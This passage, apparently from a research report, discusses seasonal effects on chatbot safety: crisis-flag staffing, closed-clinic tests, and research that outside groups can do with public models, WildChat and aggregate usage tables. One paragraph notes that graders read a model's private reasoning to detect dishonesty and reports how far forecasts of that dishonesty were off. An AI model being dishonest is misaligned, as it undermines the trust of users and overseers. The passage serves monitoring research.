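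Seasonal measures make more sense when a measure costs money each day it runs or when the facts it relies on change. A company that employs people to review crisis flags should schedule them according to how many flags it expects, including at night and on New Year's Day. It should also keep opening hours up to date so that its chatbot doesn't send someone to a clinic that is closed for the holidays. Neither measure requires weaker protection at other times.

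Recording the date, publishing results by group and reweighting old results take almost no work, so every developer could do them. The date and closed-clinic tests need a few thousand replies. A held-out season test for self-harm needs millions, and only a large developer with a reason to suspect a problem should start with it.

### What outside researchers can do

Researchers without access to private conversations can run the date and closed-clinic tests on any public model. They can also ask a chatbot the same questions every week for a year, recording the date and model version each time. This would reveal changes in the model's answers, including those caused by unannounced updates, but not changes in its users.

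Outside researchers can also replay public conversations. WildChat includes conversations from every month of the year, so they could compare a model's replies to summer and winter conversations, but only for common failures such as made-up facts. They can't see a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders used to detect dishonesty. In the WildChat test, forecasts of dishonesty and similar problems were wrong by an average factor of 3.1 without the reasoning and 2.5 with it, though the difference could be due to chance.

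Outside researchers depend on AI companies for data on users at risk. The most useful data to request is a table of daily counts by country and age band, with the number of active users and the date of every change to the model or classifier. A company could produce this table without releasing any conversations, and researchers could combine it with public records of school terms and holidays to look for a calendar effect.
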